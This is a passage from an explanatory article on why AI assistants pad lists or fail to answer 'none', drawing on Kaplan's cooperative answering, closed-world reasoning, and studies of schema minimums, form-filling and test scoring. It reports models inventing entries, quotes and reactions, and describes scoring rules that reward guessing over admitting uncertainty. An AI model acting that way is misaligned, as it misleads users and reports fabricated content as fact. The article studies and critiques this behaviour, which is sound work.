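# Teaching AI assistants to give an empty or very short answer to a list request

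## What a correct short or empty list is

In a list request, a person asks an AI assistant to name every item that meets a condition, or a stated number of such items. Examples are the requests in an email or the errors in a program. The items that meet the condition make up the answer set, which can be empty. Mauritius, for instance, has no land border with any country, so an assistant asked to list its land neighbours should reply "none". This example comes from a contest that the AKBC (2026) workshop set for language models, the text-predicting programs behind assistants.

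Mauritius has no land borders, so "none" is a true empty answer when a user asks which countries border it by land. An assistant that replies "Madagascar", which lies across a wide stretch of ocean, has padded the list, meaning it has included an entry that does not belong. The opposite mistake is a false empty answer, which is a reply of "none" when at least one item exists. "None" would be a false empty answer for the Dominican Republic, which shares an island with Haiti. An assistant that always replied "none" would never pad a list, so the difficulty is fixing one mistake without causing the other.

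A padded entry is also easier for a reader to catch than a missing one, because the reader can look up each entry on the list but has to make the list again to find what was left out. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) draws this contrast in a study of language models that write answer keys for tests. Those models erred mostly by leaving out valid answers. Padding is common, but a remedy that shortens all lists could lead to more missing entries, which are harder to notice.

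### Five situations that look alike

An assistant can have good reason to return little or nothing in at least five situations, and each calls for a different reply.

| Situation | What the reply should contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The set is empty, and the assistant has grounds to say so | A plain "none", with the ground if it is not obvious | "None. Mauritius is an island state with no land borders." |
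| A search found nothing | What the search covered, and what it left out | "I found no message from your landlord in the inbox. I did not search the archive." |
| The model does not know | An admission of that, and no claim about the set | "I don't know who sponsored the 1994 village fair." |
| The question rests on something that does not exist | The name of the missing thing | "The university did not teach that course in spring 1977, so nobody failed it." |
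| The set has fewer items than the request asked for | The real items, their number, and nothing more | "You asked for three land neighbours of the Dominican Republic. It has one, Haiti." |

An assistant might answer "none" because a country has no land borders, because a search found nothing, or because nobody has opened the relevant archive. A reader could not tell which from the word alone. An empty search is a null result, which may or may not mean that nothing exists. "I don't know" is an abstention, which makes no claim about the answer set.

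Researchers do not always distinguish between a model saying "I don't know" and a model pointing out a fault in the question. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tests whether models decline questions they cannot properly answer, and its grading instructions count both replies as abstention. This is sensible for testing whether a model makes things up, but less useful for finding out whether it spotted a false assumption or merely hedged.

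Even careful people can mistake a short list for an empty one. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (Zhang, 2026) corrects the answer key of a test about long documents. One question asks for "another two companies" from a slide deck where only one further contact has a phone number. The correct answer looked like an empty list through two rounds of review, until a mechanical check found the one contact.

### Why a list request suggests that items exist

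The best account of why a bare "none" can mislead is S. Jerrold Kaplan's *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions* (1978). In the late 1970s, Kaplan built CO-OP at the University of Pennsylvania, a program that answered English questions from a database. The paper starts from the convention that, in cooperative conversation, someone who asks a question should leave the other person more than one possible answer.

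Every direct answer to the question "Which departments that sell knives also sell blade sharpeners?" except "none" implies that some department sells knives. A customer who believed that no department did would already know the answer was "none" and have no reason to ask, so a listener can infer that the customer does not believe this. Kaplan calls the proposition that some department sells knives a presumption of the question, because all but one of the direct answers imply it. A presupposition is stronger, because every direct answer implies it. For example, "On which day does John go to his weekly piano lesson?" presupposes that John takes piano lessons, so if he takes none, no day is a correct answer.

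The same reasoning applies to the list as a whole. Any answer other than "none" implies that the list has at least one item, so someone who was sure it was empty would not normally ask for it. A request therefore suggests only that the asker does not believe the list is empty. The asker may have no idea or may be wrong, so an assistant should not treat the request as proof that there is something to list.

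If the asker is wrong and the listener doesn't say so, the silence confirms the mistake. In Kaplan's example, a user wants to know which students got an F in the course CIS500 in spring 1977, and a system that answers only the literal question returns the empty set. The user asks whether anyone failed, and the system says no. The user asks how many people passed, and it says zero. The user has to ask a fourth question, whether the university gave the course that spring, to learn that it did not. Every answer was correct, and Kaplan called this behaviour stonewalling. *A Brief Overview of Cooperative Answering* (Corella and Lewison, 2009) contrasts this exchange with a reply that would have ended it at once by telling the user that the university did not give CIS500 in spring 1977.

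CO-OP produced replies of this kind with a simple method. It turned each question into a small graph of sets and the relations between them. "Which students got Fs in Linguistics courses?" gave four sets: students, Fs, Linguistics and courses. If the query found something, the program gave the answer. If it found nothing, the program ran each connected piece of the graph as a separate query to see which were empty. If the database held no linguistics courses, the reply was "I don't know of any linguistics courses", which implies the literal answer and explains it. When several pieces were empty, the program reported the smallest.

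In a sample session on a live database at the National Center for Atmospheric Research, CO-OP distinguished empty results caused by a mistaken assumption in the question from other empty results. The user, a hypothetical department head looking for research funding, asked who sponsored active projects in mass storage. CO-OP replied that there were no known projects in mass storage, which corrected the assumption that some existed. Later the user asked what NASA Headquarters sponsored in numerical methods. CO-OP could find no mistaken assumption in this question, since NASA Headquarters did sponsor projects, but none in that area. It therefore reported no known matches and offered a list of what NASA Headquarters sponsored in other areas.

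The method requires much more checking as a query gains conditions. A query that joins N conditions has 2^N − 2 shorter versions, as Corella and Lewison point out, so ten conditions give 1,022 possible explanations to check. A program has to limit how many it checks, and a person reading the reply will want one or two at most.

Readers seem to prefer an explanation of why there is no answer. In *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?*, Kim, Pavlick and colleagues (2021) took 100 questions that had no answer because they rested on a false assumption, and showed five raters competing replies to each. The raters preferred a reply that named the assumption to one that only said the question was unanswerable. They also preferred it to a reply padded with a random sentence from a related article, so length alone does not explain the result. One question of this type in their data is about the stock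 symbol of Mars candy. Mars has no symbol because it is not publicly traded, and a reader told only "none" would be left to wonder why.

Most questions do not contain a false assumption, so an assistant that looks for one everywhere risks objecting to sound questions. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, labelled 100 questions that people had put to a chatbot and found that about 13 rested on something false. Of the methods they tried for catching such questions, those that caught more also tended to object to more questions that were fine. On a set of questions about cancer, Gemini 3 Flash rejected at least 93% of the false assumptions but accepted at most a third of the true ones. When Wang and colleagues weighted the scores by the 13% rate, simply answering the question scored higher than every special method. A sample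 of 100 gives only a rough rate, and they expect it to be higher in fields such as medicine and law. Still, an assistant should probably say that something does not exist only when it has checked.

### When an empty lookup proves absence

CO-OP's wording was "I don't know of any", which is a weaker claim than "there are none". Whether a program may say "there are none" depends on what its database leaves out.

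In *On Closed World Data Bases*, Reiter (1977) named the two possible policies for missing entries. Under the closed-world assumption, whatever the database does not record or imply is false. An airline's database lists every flight, so if it has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse, that flight does not connect the two cities. Under the open-world assumption, what the database does not record may still be true.

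The choice can change the list. Reiter imagines a school with four teachers and a table of who teaches whom, in which two of the four appear next to student B. If a user asks who does not teach B, the closed-world answer is the other two teachers. The open-world answer is an empty list, because the table never states that anybody does not teach B. The empty list means only that the system could not prove that any particular teacher does not teach B, and a user who concluded that all four teach B would be misled.

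An empty lookup proves absence only under the closed-world assumption, which, as Reiter states, presumes total knowledge of the domain. The assumption can also lead to contradictions when records are vague. Suppose a record shows that one of two invoices is wrong, but not which one. The system cannot prove that the first is wrong, so it concludes that the first is right. It concludes the same about the second, which contradicts the record. Its list of wrong invoices would then be empty even though one invoice is wrong.

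Most large collections of facts have gaps. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a small database entry on Marie Curie that lists her Polish citizenship but omits her Russian and French ones. Closed-world reasoning, which treats any missing fact as false, correctly answers "no" to "Was she an Australian citizen?" but wrongly answers "no" to "Was she a French citizen?" Open-world reasoning answers "unknown" to both and can never answer "no" to anything. Razniewski and colleagues regard both policies as too extreme and describe compromises. One is to mark part of the data as complete. If the database records that its list of Curie's doctoral students is complete, then a physicist missing from that list was not her student, but she may still have had citizenships that the database doesn't list. A cruder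 compromise is to assume that if an entry gives at least one value of some kind, it gives them all. Under that rule, an entry that lists one award shows that there was only one, but an entry that lists no pets does not show that there were none.

Whether an assistant can rule something out depends on how much its evidence covers. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) requires that the evidence be complete for whatever it covers and that it cover everything the question asks about. The paper's example is the question of whether any paper at a conference, in any track, had a certain phrase in its title. If the phrase doesn't appear in the official index of the whole conference, the assistant can answer "no". It can't justify that answer from the top 20 results of a keyword search or from a complete index of the main track alone, even if the titles on the screen are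 identical in all three cases.

Small language models, at least, handle this badly. Min and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma-4-12B without any special instructions, and the models answered "no" in 37%, 41% and 76% of the cases where the evidence did not justify it. All three were less likely to make the opposite mistake of answering "unknown" when the evidence was complete. They did worst when only the type of source showed that the evidence was partial. None of these models is among the strongest in late 2026, so the rates are weak evidence of how the strongest assistants behave.

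The same condition applies to everyday list requests. If a user pastes in an email and asks what requests it contains, the model can see all the evidence and can conclude that there are none. If the user asks what their manager wants from them this week, the same email is only part of the evidence. A model's memory of its training text has many gaps that the model cannot inspect, so failing to recall an item almost never proves that none exists. Finding the errors in a program is a less clear case, because all the code is there but the errors aren't marked, and a reader can go through every line and still miss one.

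### Training, precision and recall

Developers usually start by training a language model on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. This gives it most of its knowledge and its habits of phrasing, including whatever habits writers have when they make lists. They then fine-tune it, which is more training of the same kind on a much smaller set of requests paired with good replies. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a scorer gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scorer can be an automatic check, such as running a program to see whether it works, or a reward model, which is a second model trained on judgements about which of two answers is better. None of these stages refers directly to the answer set, so a true empty answer becomes more likely only if the examples include such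 answers or the scorer gives them credit.

For lists the usual scores are precision and recall. Precision is the share of the listed items that are right, and recall is the share of the right items that are listed. If L is the list and A the answer set, then

precision = |L ∩ A| / |L|  and  recall = |L ∩ A| / |A|

where the bars mean "the number of items in". F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both are. Suppose an assistant lists Haiti, Cuba and Jamaica as the land neighbours of the Dominican Republic. Its recall is 1, its precision is one third, and its F1 is 0.5. Padding lowers precision and leaves recall alone, while a false empty answer has a recall of zero.

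Recall is the harder of the two to measure because it requires knowing how many correct answers exist. In an example from Razniewski and colleagues, a sample entry lists two of Curie's awards out of a true total of 37, so its recall is about 5%.

The formulas also fail on the request about Mauritius. The answer set is empty, so recall is zero divided by zero whatever the assistant says. If the assistant correctly replies "none", its list is empty too, and precision is also zero divided by zero. Whoever writes the scoring program has to add a rule for this case, and depending on that rule, a correct reply could get full marks or zero.

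## How stated counts and required fields make models pad lists

People often put a number in a list request, as in "give me five reasons". Software does the same when it requires a model's reply to fit a fixed layout with a certain number of entries. If there are fewer true items than the request calls for, the model can stop early, mark the remaining places as empty, or pad the list with false ones. Most models that researchers have tested tend to pad.

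### Asking for 25 answers when only a few exist

Language models padded lists before today's assistants existed. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) gave language models 95 trivia questions, each phrased as the opening of a list of 25. One began "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings", although the rings have only five. No question had more than 15 correct answers according to the paper's main text, or 10 according to an appendix, so a model that continued to 25 had to run out of correct answers.

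The models usually listed correct answers first, then invented ones, and finally repeats of earlier entries. Within a family of models trained on the same text, the larger ones gave more correct answers, but they invented entries where the smaller ones repeated earlier ones. This is arguably worse for the user, who can easily spot a repeated entry but has to look up an invented one.

Ivgi and colleagues also tested questions with no true answers, which they made by replacing the subjects of real questions with made-up names. One prompt began a list of 25 manga by Haru Tanemura, an artist who does not exist. The right reply was to point that out, but the Pythia models, a family of research models in eight sizes, never did. Invented entries accounted for about 15% of the answers from models with under a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and over 30% from the larger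 ones.

Removing the number from the trivia prompts did not stop models from inventing answers. The average number of invented answers per list still rose from 2.9 in the smallest Pythia models to 6.2 in the largest. When prompted to list facts they were sure of and stop when they ran out, nearly all the chat-trained models invented more than before.

These experiments are weak evidence about current assistants. Many of the models had learned only to continue text, and the natural continuation of "The following 25 colors" is 25 entries. All the models also answered from memory, so the results can't show whether stating a number makes a list worse when the model is given the whole source.

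### A minimum count on real documents

Barali and Paudel (2026) tested this in *Padding to k*. Programs usually ask a model for JSON, a text format with named fields, and describe the fields they want in a schema. A schema can set a minimum count for a list with the keyword "minItems".

In one of the study's examples, the sender of a short email asks the recipient what share of their time they expect to spend on a certain matter, adds that the accounting group knows the figure will be a guess, and signs off. The email contains one request, but the schema for the prompt "List all the requests." required at least three entries. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, returned three: the question, the remark about the accounting group, and "Thanks, Alan".

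Barali and Paudel picked that email to illustrate the problem, but their figures come from 558 real documents, including emails, receipts, job adverts, meeting transcripts, medical case reports and passages from novels. Each document held between zero and six items of the kind the prompt asked for. To check the answer lists, each author counted the items in 40 documents without seeing the lists. One author's counts matched the lists on 35 documents and the other's on 38. They registered their main tests before the full run, then asked eight open-weight models for one, three or five items under eight conditions.

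In six of the conditions, nothing restricted what the model could write, even when the prompt included a number. In the other two, the software that turns the model's predictions into text enforced the schema. A model writes a list in small pieces, and enforced decoding blocks any piece that would break the schema, so with a minimum of three the model cannot close the list until it has written three entries.

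| Condition | Over-long lists | True items missed | Empty documents that got an entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| No number | 34.5% | 17.0% | 34.9% |
| "Up to" a number, in the prompt's wording | 42.7% | 20.0% | 43.7% |
| "Exactly" a number, in the prompt's wording | 50.9% | 21.6% | 46.5% |
| Maximum in the schema, not enforced | 35.7% | 20.9% | 33.9% |
| Minimum in the schema, not enforced | 55.4% | 18.2% | 42.3% |
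| The same, plus a line that fewer is fine | 31.0% | 24.3% | 31.8% |
| Minimum in the schema, enforced | 90.1% | 8.6% | 82.4% |
| The same, plus an "N/A" option | 51.0% | 13.6% | 30.0% |

A list is over-long if it has more entries than the document has items, not counting repeats and placeholders such as "N/A". The column for over-long lists covers requests for three or five items from documents that held fewer. The last column covers requests for one item from the 105 documents that had none.

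Showing the models a minimum length that they were free to ignore raised the share of over-long lists from 34.5% to 55.4%. The share of true items missed hardly changed, so the extra entries were not real items that the models had previously overlooked.

A third of the lists were too long even when the schema gave no number, because models make ordinary mistakes about what counts as a request or a skill. To exclude these mistakes, Barali and Paudel looked only at documents where a model had listed exactly the right number of entries when the schema gave no number. Adding an unenforced minimum made 35.2% of those lists too long, while adding an unenforced maximum made 5.0% too long. The minimum didn't lengthen lists when the document already held enough items to meet it. The padding therefore seems to be caused by unfilled places rather than by the presence of a number in the schema.

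A stated minimum increased padding even in Gemma 4 31B, which had the lowest share of over-long lists among the eight models when the prompt gave no number. Its share rose from 14.4% to 62.5%. The effect was unclear only for the two smallest models, one of which often wrote output that the scoring program could not read. Six further open-weight models, most of them much larger and all run on hosted services, also wrote longer lists under a minimum, by an average of 0.9 to 2.4 entries depending on the model.

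### A minimum of one

Asking for at least one entry rules out a true empty answer. On the 105 empty documents, 34.9% of lists had an entry when the schema set no minimum, 42.3% when it set a minimum of one but didn't enforce it, and 82.4% when it enforced that minimum.

This is also the case developers are most likely to meet. Barali and Paudel counted minimums in a public collection of 9,542 real schemas and found that 7.7% required at least one entry in some list of strings or objects, while only 0.3% required two or more. Most schemas therefore don't cause this problem, and the tests with minimums of three and five describe a rare setting. How often real programs encounter an empty document is unknown, because Barali and Paudel chose their documents to cover each number of items about equally.

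### Reasoning before answering

Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma 4 31B and Kimi K3 all padded lists more when they wrote out their reasoning before answering, although the extra room to check whether the items had run out might have been expected to help. Under an unenforced minimum, between 43% and 47% of Qwen3.5-9B's lists were over-long with reasoning off, and between 81% and 83% with it on. Gemma 4 31B went from 61.8% to 66.1%. Kimi K3, a much larger model, was tested on a smaller scale.

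A phrase search found mentions of the shortage in the reasoning for 88% to 89% of Qwen3.5-9B's padded lists. The evidence covers only three models, and a phrase search can misread what a passage means. Still, the result suggests that better reading alone would not fix this kind of padding, because the model treats the minimum as a requirement.

### Why a source check misses so much

Developers who worry about invented entries often have a program search the source document for each entry. This works well against invention. In Barali and Paudel's data, only 0.6% of the invented entries passed such a check.

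Most of the padding, however, was grounded padding, meaning real text from the source that is not the kind of item requested. It made up 62.9% of the extra entries under an unenforced minimum and 79.6% under an enforced one. On a receipt with a single purchase, Qwen3.5-9B listed the purchase and then "SUB TOTAL" and "GRAND TOTAL". When asked for the skills in a job advert, excluding tools and technologies, Olmo 3.1 32B found the one skill and added Java, Python, React JS and Redux.

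A source check tests whether an entry's words appear in the document, so about two thirds of the grounded padding passed. Under an unenforced minimum, 46.6% of all extra entries passed. Only 80.6% of the correct entries did. Some of the correct entries that failed were summaries of what people had said in meetings, which would not match the document word for word.

Other extra entries came from splitting a true item in two. When asked for five quotations from a passage that had three, gpt-oss-20b split two of them and reached five. The count is wrong, but a reader loses little. The invented entries could be more misleading. When Ministral 3 14B had to list five medications from a case report that mentioned three, it added a contrast agent and a sedative, each followed by "(if applicable)".

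### What each remedy costs

The simplest remedy is to add a sentence telling the model what to do when there are too few items. Barali and Paudel kept the unenforced minimum and added "If the document contains fewer than k, list all available ones", with the number in place of k. Over-long lists fell from 55.4% to 31.0%, slightly below the level with no number. But the models also left out more of the true items, 24.3% compared with 17.0% when they saw no number.

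The averages hide large differences between models. For Gemma 4 31B, the sentence cut over-long lists from 62.5% to 16.0%, and the model missed slightly fewer items than with no number. Olmo 3.1 32B missed 34.6% of the true items with the sentence and 11.5% with no number. Qwen3.5-27B still padded its lists, 42.2% of which were over-long with the sentence, compared with 23.1% with no number. Developers who adopt this remedy should therefore test it on the model they use, and count missing items as well as extra ones.

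Replacing the minimum with "up to three" explicitly allows fewer items, but 42.7% of lists were over-long with this kind of wording, a larger share than with no number. Lists still became shorter on average because the number shortened very long lists, though it also lengthened some short ones. F1, the combined measure of precision and recall, rose from 0.53 to 0.60, the best of any condition. A developer who looked only at F1 or average length would see an improvement and miss the growing share of padded lists. Some of the change may also come from the wording, because "up to three" replaced the instruction to list everything.

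With a maximum in the schema, 35.7% of lists were over-long, almost the same as without one, but the models missed more true items. A maximum helps little, though it does not have the harmful effect of a minimum.

When decoding enforces the minimum, the model needs a permitted way to fill a place without inventing content. Barali and Paudel told the models to enter "N/A" when the information was not available. This reduced the share of over-long lists from 90.1% to 51.0%. It worked better on the empty documents, where the share with a made-up or misplaced entry fell from 82.4% to 30.0%. But the share of missed items rose from 8.6% to 13.6%. Ministral 3 14B used "N/A" freely and padded only 24.3% of its lists, but it missed 29.4% of the true items, about three times as many as without the option.

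The most damaging practice was retrying after a failed schema check, which many developers probably regard as a safeguard. Some software libraries check a reply against the schema and, if it fails, send it back to the model with the error message. Barali and Paudel did this once for each list that fell short of an unenforced minimum, although many of these lists were correct. After the retry, the share of over-long lists rose from 10.0% to 69.0% for Qwen3.5-9B, from 14.0% to 78.3% for Kimi K3, and from 11.2% to 44.0% for Gemma 4 31B, which did best. The error message repeats the minimum and indicates only that the list was too short. Nobody has reported what happens if the message also explains that a short list is acceptable.

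An enforced minimum could still be reasonable for developers who have a person review every entry and for whom a missed item would be a serious problem. With the minimum enforced, the models listed so much that they missed only 8.6% of true items, the lowest share of any condition. However, only about 35% of the entries were right, so the reviewer would have to delete many of them.

### Forms with no honest answer

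Most of Barali and Paudel's documents contained at least one true item to list. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) studied inputs with no information that could answer the question. One set had 40 social-media posts with the number of likes and replies but not the text of any reply. The question was how people were reacting.

Usman kept the posts and the question the same and changed only the format of the answer:

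- In prose, the model wrote two to four sentences and could simply say that it had no replies to go on.
- In JSON with escape values, every field accepted either "insufficient_evidence" or null, the JSON value for "nothing here".
- In JSON with required fields, the model had to choose a sentiment from fixed options, fill a list that had a minimum count, and supply a representative quote. No field had an escape value.

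Nobody could know what was in the replies, so any definite claim about them was made up. A simple program could therefore score the JSON, while another language model judged the prose.

| Model | Invented a reaction in prose | In JSON with escape values | In JSON with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% (refused 40 of 40 times) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
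| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% (refused 39 of 53 times) |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

The result is clearest for GPT-5.5, which made up a reaction in one of 40 prose answers, in none of the forms with escape values, and in all 40 forms with required fields. It could evidently detect that the evidence was missing, but whether it told the reader depended on the format.

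Usman concludes that the form causes models to invent reactions. This conclusion fits GPT-5.5 much better than most of the other models. Sonnet 4.6 made up a reaction in 98% of its prose answers, and seven of the nine open-weight models did so in more than 85% of theirs, so required fields could not raise those rates much. An escape value did little to help these models, probably because they did not treat the missing replies as a reason to hold back.

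A written instruction did not reliably fix the problem. Usman told six models not to infer sentiment and to state when there was no reaction data. With required fields, the instruction made no difference to four of them, including GPT-5.5. It completely stopped the open-weight model phi-4 from inferring sentiment, and Opus 4.8 mostly refrained with or without it. Each model had only ten trials, but the result suggests that an instruction that works in prose may fail when the same task is moved into JSON.

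#### When a refusal breaks the program

When the fields were required, Haiku 4.5 invented nothing because it refused to fill in the form and instead explained in prose why it couldn't do so honestly. A person would find that helpful, but a program that expects JSON can't read it and would treat it as a failure. Usman calls this the "refusal tax". Across the experiment, only GPT-5.5 with escape values avoided both inventions and broken replies.

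A second set of inputs consisted of 20 customer-support tickets for calls that nobody had transcribed, with required fields for the customer's mood, main complaints and a quote. Opus 4.8 returned JSON of its own design, with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. This still broke the schema, but a program could read the reason and pass it on.

Haiku and Sonnet refused all 20 tickets in prose. Sonnet's refusals are surprising because it had invented the mood of a crowd in 90% of the earlier forms. They show that a good result on one kind of form may not carry over to another. When Usman supplied the transcripts, GPT-5.5 and all three Claude models filled in every field correctly, so they were not refusing everything.

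#### Which fields cause the trouble

On the tickets, too, GPT-5.5 invented something in every form with required fields, mainly because it chose a mood for the customer in all 20 trials. It invented complaints for the list with a minimum count in three trials, and it never invented a quote, writing "no quote available" instead.

The difference is that free text has room for a disclaimer, unlike a choice between fixed options. Usman groups lists with a minimum count with fixed options, as places where no hedge fits, but the three-in-20 result suggests otherwise. An entry in a list of complaints is free text, so a model can write "none recorded" there. For list requests, GPT-5.5's rate here is closer to 15% than to 100%, though 20 trials give only a rough estimate.

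#### Enforced decoding with an escape value

A model that is only shown a schema can refuse in prose instead of filling it in, as Haiku did. Usman therefore repeated the test on the social-media posts with enforced decoding, which prevents this. Five open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters invented a reaction in 98% to 100% of trials without an escape value, and in 100% of trials with escape values available.

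Over 203 trials, the models never used an escape value for the sentiment, the themes or the quote, but they used one 12 times for a fourth field, how controversial the post was. In a typical one of those 12 cases, the model labeled the reaction positive, listed three themes, quoted a reply that nobody wrote, and then marked the evidence about the controversy as insufficient.

Usman argues that the models noticed the option and declined to use it where it would mean giving no answer, but the data don't require the choice to have been deliberate. The same five models had made up a reaction in 82% to 100% of their prose answers, where they were free to say they didn't know. They may have assigned a higher probability to a specific sentiment than to "insufficient_evidence".

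### Where the two studies differ

The studies' findings on escape values appear to conflict. Under enforced decoding, Usman's models never used one where it mattered, while Barali and Paudel's models used "N/A" often enough to cut over-long lists by almost half.

Size accounts for some of this. Barali and Paudel's two smallest models barely used the option and still padded 89.6% and 83.0% of their lists. But Usman's phi-4 and Barali and Paudel's Ministral 3 14B are about the same size and behaved very differently. The tasks also differed, and seeing that an email contains no second request is probably easier than not guessing a crowd's mood from 12,400 likes. Neither study separates the effect of size from the effect of the task.

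The two studies also found different kinds of padding. Usman's inputs had no replies or customer statements to copy, so the model had to invent any quote or theme it gave. A source check would catch an invented quote. Barali and Paudel's documents were full of plausible text, and their models mostly padded with that, which a source check is less likely to catch. Real work looks more like the second case, since an email with no requests still contains sentences a model can use. A test built only on inputs with nothing to copy would therefore make source checks look more useful than they are.

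The main gap in the evidence is on closed models, which developers can use only through their makers' services. Barali and Paudel ran none, and excluded Claude models specifically because one had helped to prepare the answer lists. Usman tested four, but never on a document that contained some true items but fewer than requested. The closest measurement is GPT-5.5's three invented lists in 20, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models since. This is too little evidence to assume either that the strongest assistants pad lists as often as Gemma 4 31B or that they have stopped.

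### Is padding an error if the schema requires it?

Someone could object that the models in these experiments were only following instructions. The schema required at least three items, and the model returned three. Some tests of instruction following give credit for this, since they score whether a response meets the stated count.

Barali and Paudel faced the question directly, because "List all the requests" and a minimum of three cannot both be met with true entries when an email has one request. They decided before the full run that the instruction should win, and gave three reasons:

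1. The instruction concerns the document at hand, while a developer writes a schema once for many documents without having seen any of them.
2. A short list is correct data, and a placeholder tells the reader that items are missing. A padded list is wrong and passes every check of its format.
3. If the minimum won, any filler would be acceptable, including invented entries.

The third reason seems the strongest. The first is open to challenge, because a developer may also reuse the instruction for thousands of documents, and may have set the minimum deliberately because another program fails on short lists. Even so, a developer is very unlikely to want "Thanks, Alan" in a list of requests, and most likely set the minimum believing there would always be enough items.

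A model can also avoid the conflict by returning the one real request followed by two entries of "N/A", which satisfies the minimum without misleading anyone. Barali and Paudel accept this as a correct answer. But when the minimum was not enforced, only 5.6% of outputs indicated the shortage without also padding the list.

Enforced decoding shifts more of the responsibility to whoever wrote the schema, because the model can no longer return a short list. If its entries must come from fixed options with no escape value, it can't write a placeholder either, and every reply it can give will be false. The 90.1% rate under enforcement therefore partly reflects the decoder, as Barali and Paudel acknowledge. The measured effect on list length is the same regardless of which instruction one thinks should take priority.

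### What the developer's tools encourage

Companies that sell access to models provide their own tools for enforcing schemas, and the details of those tools affect which of these problems a developer will have.

OpenAI's developer guide *Structured outputs* says that a schema must mark every field as required, though a field can accept null when there is no value to give. The tool can also enforce a minimum number of items in a list. The guide warns that following the schema can lead a model to hallucinate when the input is unrelated to the schema, and suggests telling the model to return empty values in that case.

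Anthropic's tool enforces a minimum list length only if it is zero or one, according to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*. If a developer sets a minimum of three, most of the company's helper libraries move it into the field's written description, and some then check the reply against the original schema. The minimum then reaches the model as text, but the decoder does not enforce it. This is the condition that raised over-long lists to 55.4% in Barali and Paudel's study. A program that resends the request after a failed check would add the retry problem.

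Escape values can also run into technical limits. Anthropic allows at most 16 fields per request that accept more than one type of value, and a field that accepts either text or null counts towards the limit. Both Anthropic and Google Cloud's *Structured output* recommend using fewer optional fields when a schema is too complex. The advice makes sense for speed, but developers who follow it should make sure that each newly required field still accepts a value that marks the information as missing.

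Lists are easier to handle than most fields because a required list can have zero entries unless the schema sets a minimum, so the empty list already serves as the escape value. Barali and Paudel's first recommendation is to leave out the minimum wherever the document determines how many items there are. If another program requires a minimum, they suggest adding a sentence to tell the model that fewer items are fine, testing the result, and never sending back the error message alone. Neither study tried having the model decide first whether there was anything to list. Leaving out the minimum removes only the padding that the minimum caused. With no number anywhere in the request, the eight models still gave at least one entry for 34.9% of the empty documents.

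## How graders and reward models favour fuller answers

Some of the padding that remains when a request doesn't say how many items to list may come from how models are scored. Developers choose between versions of a model by their scores on public tests, and they train models to give replies that a reward model scores highly. Both kinds of score can rank a fuller answer above a shorter, more correct one.

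### Why right-or-wrong marking pays for guesses

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for anything else, so a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this rule encourages models to keep guessing. Suppose a model estimates a one-in-ten chance that a certain date is someone's birthday. Giving that date scores a tenth of a point on average, while admitting ignorance scores nothing. Guessing scores better on average at any level of doubt, because some answer always has at least a small chance of being right. Declining to answer can score better only if the test deducts points for errors or awards some for admitting ignorance.

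If two models differ only in that one admits when it is unsure and the other guesses, the one that guesses will score higher on average on every test of this kind. A company that releases its highest-scoring version will therefore release the model that guesses.

In mid-2025 Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Its grading instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations. An invented answer could therefore score higher than an honest "I don't know", although this is inferred from the instructions and not from measured scores.

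Kalai and colleagues argue from incentives. They did not train the same model under two marking rules and compare the results, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### How this applies to lists

A test can mark "none" as correct, unlike "I don't know". If some requests in a test have no correct items and the test accepts "none" for them, a model scores best by saying "none" whenever that is the most likely answer. But if every request has at least one correct item, "none" always scores zero. Developers who tune a model on such a test reward "none" no more than "I don't know".

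Short lists can run into the same problem even when some correct answers exist. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) tests AI systems on 130 long web-search tasks, one of which asks for five pieces of furniture. The scoring program checks each piece separately and averages the five results, so a system that finds three suitable pieces scores 0.6 whether it stops there or adds two unsuitable ones. Adding doubtful entries doesn't lower the score, and it might raise it if any turn out to be right. But when a condition applies to the whole task, such as a budget, one bad entry can remove the credit for the others.

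### When a short list deserves a lower mark

Human annotators for *Mind2Web 2* also sorted the mistakes that five search systems made on 30 of the tasks. They used the label "incompleteness" both for replies with fewer items than the task required and for replies in which the system said it could not find the information.

The label is fair on this test because at least two experts tried each task by hand and confirmed that it was feasible before it was included. The missing items therefore existed, and some systems had stopped searching too early. In that case, an honest "I could not find it" is still a failure. It is less harmful than an invented product, but the two count the same in the averaged score.

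The same label would be unfair on a request that nobody had checked. If a shop sells only three sofas that meet the conditions, a list of three is complete. Even a checked task can go out of date, because in 57 of the tasks the answer explicitly depends on the date or on details that often change, such as prices. If a product sells out, the shorter list becomes the right one, and a scoring program that still divides by five will score it too low.

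IFEval, an instruction-following test and one of the ten tests that Kalai and colleagues checked, scores whether a reply obeys instructions such as highlighting at least three sections. A minimum is reasonable there because a writer can always add another section, but the sender of an email has already fixed the number of requests in it. If the email contains fewer than three, a grader that treated "list three requests" like "write three sections" would pass a padded list and fail the correct reply.

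### What a reward model learns from pairs of answers

A reward model learns from pairs of replies to the same request, each with a record of which one a person or another model preferred. It gives every reply a score, r, and the usual formula turns two scores into a prediction:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where P is the predicted chance that a judge prefers reply A. Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of one point predicts that A wins about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices.

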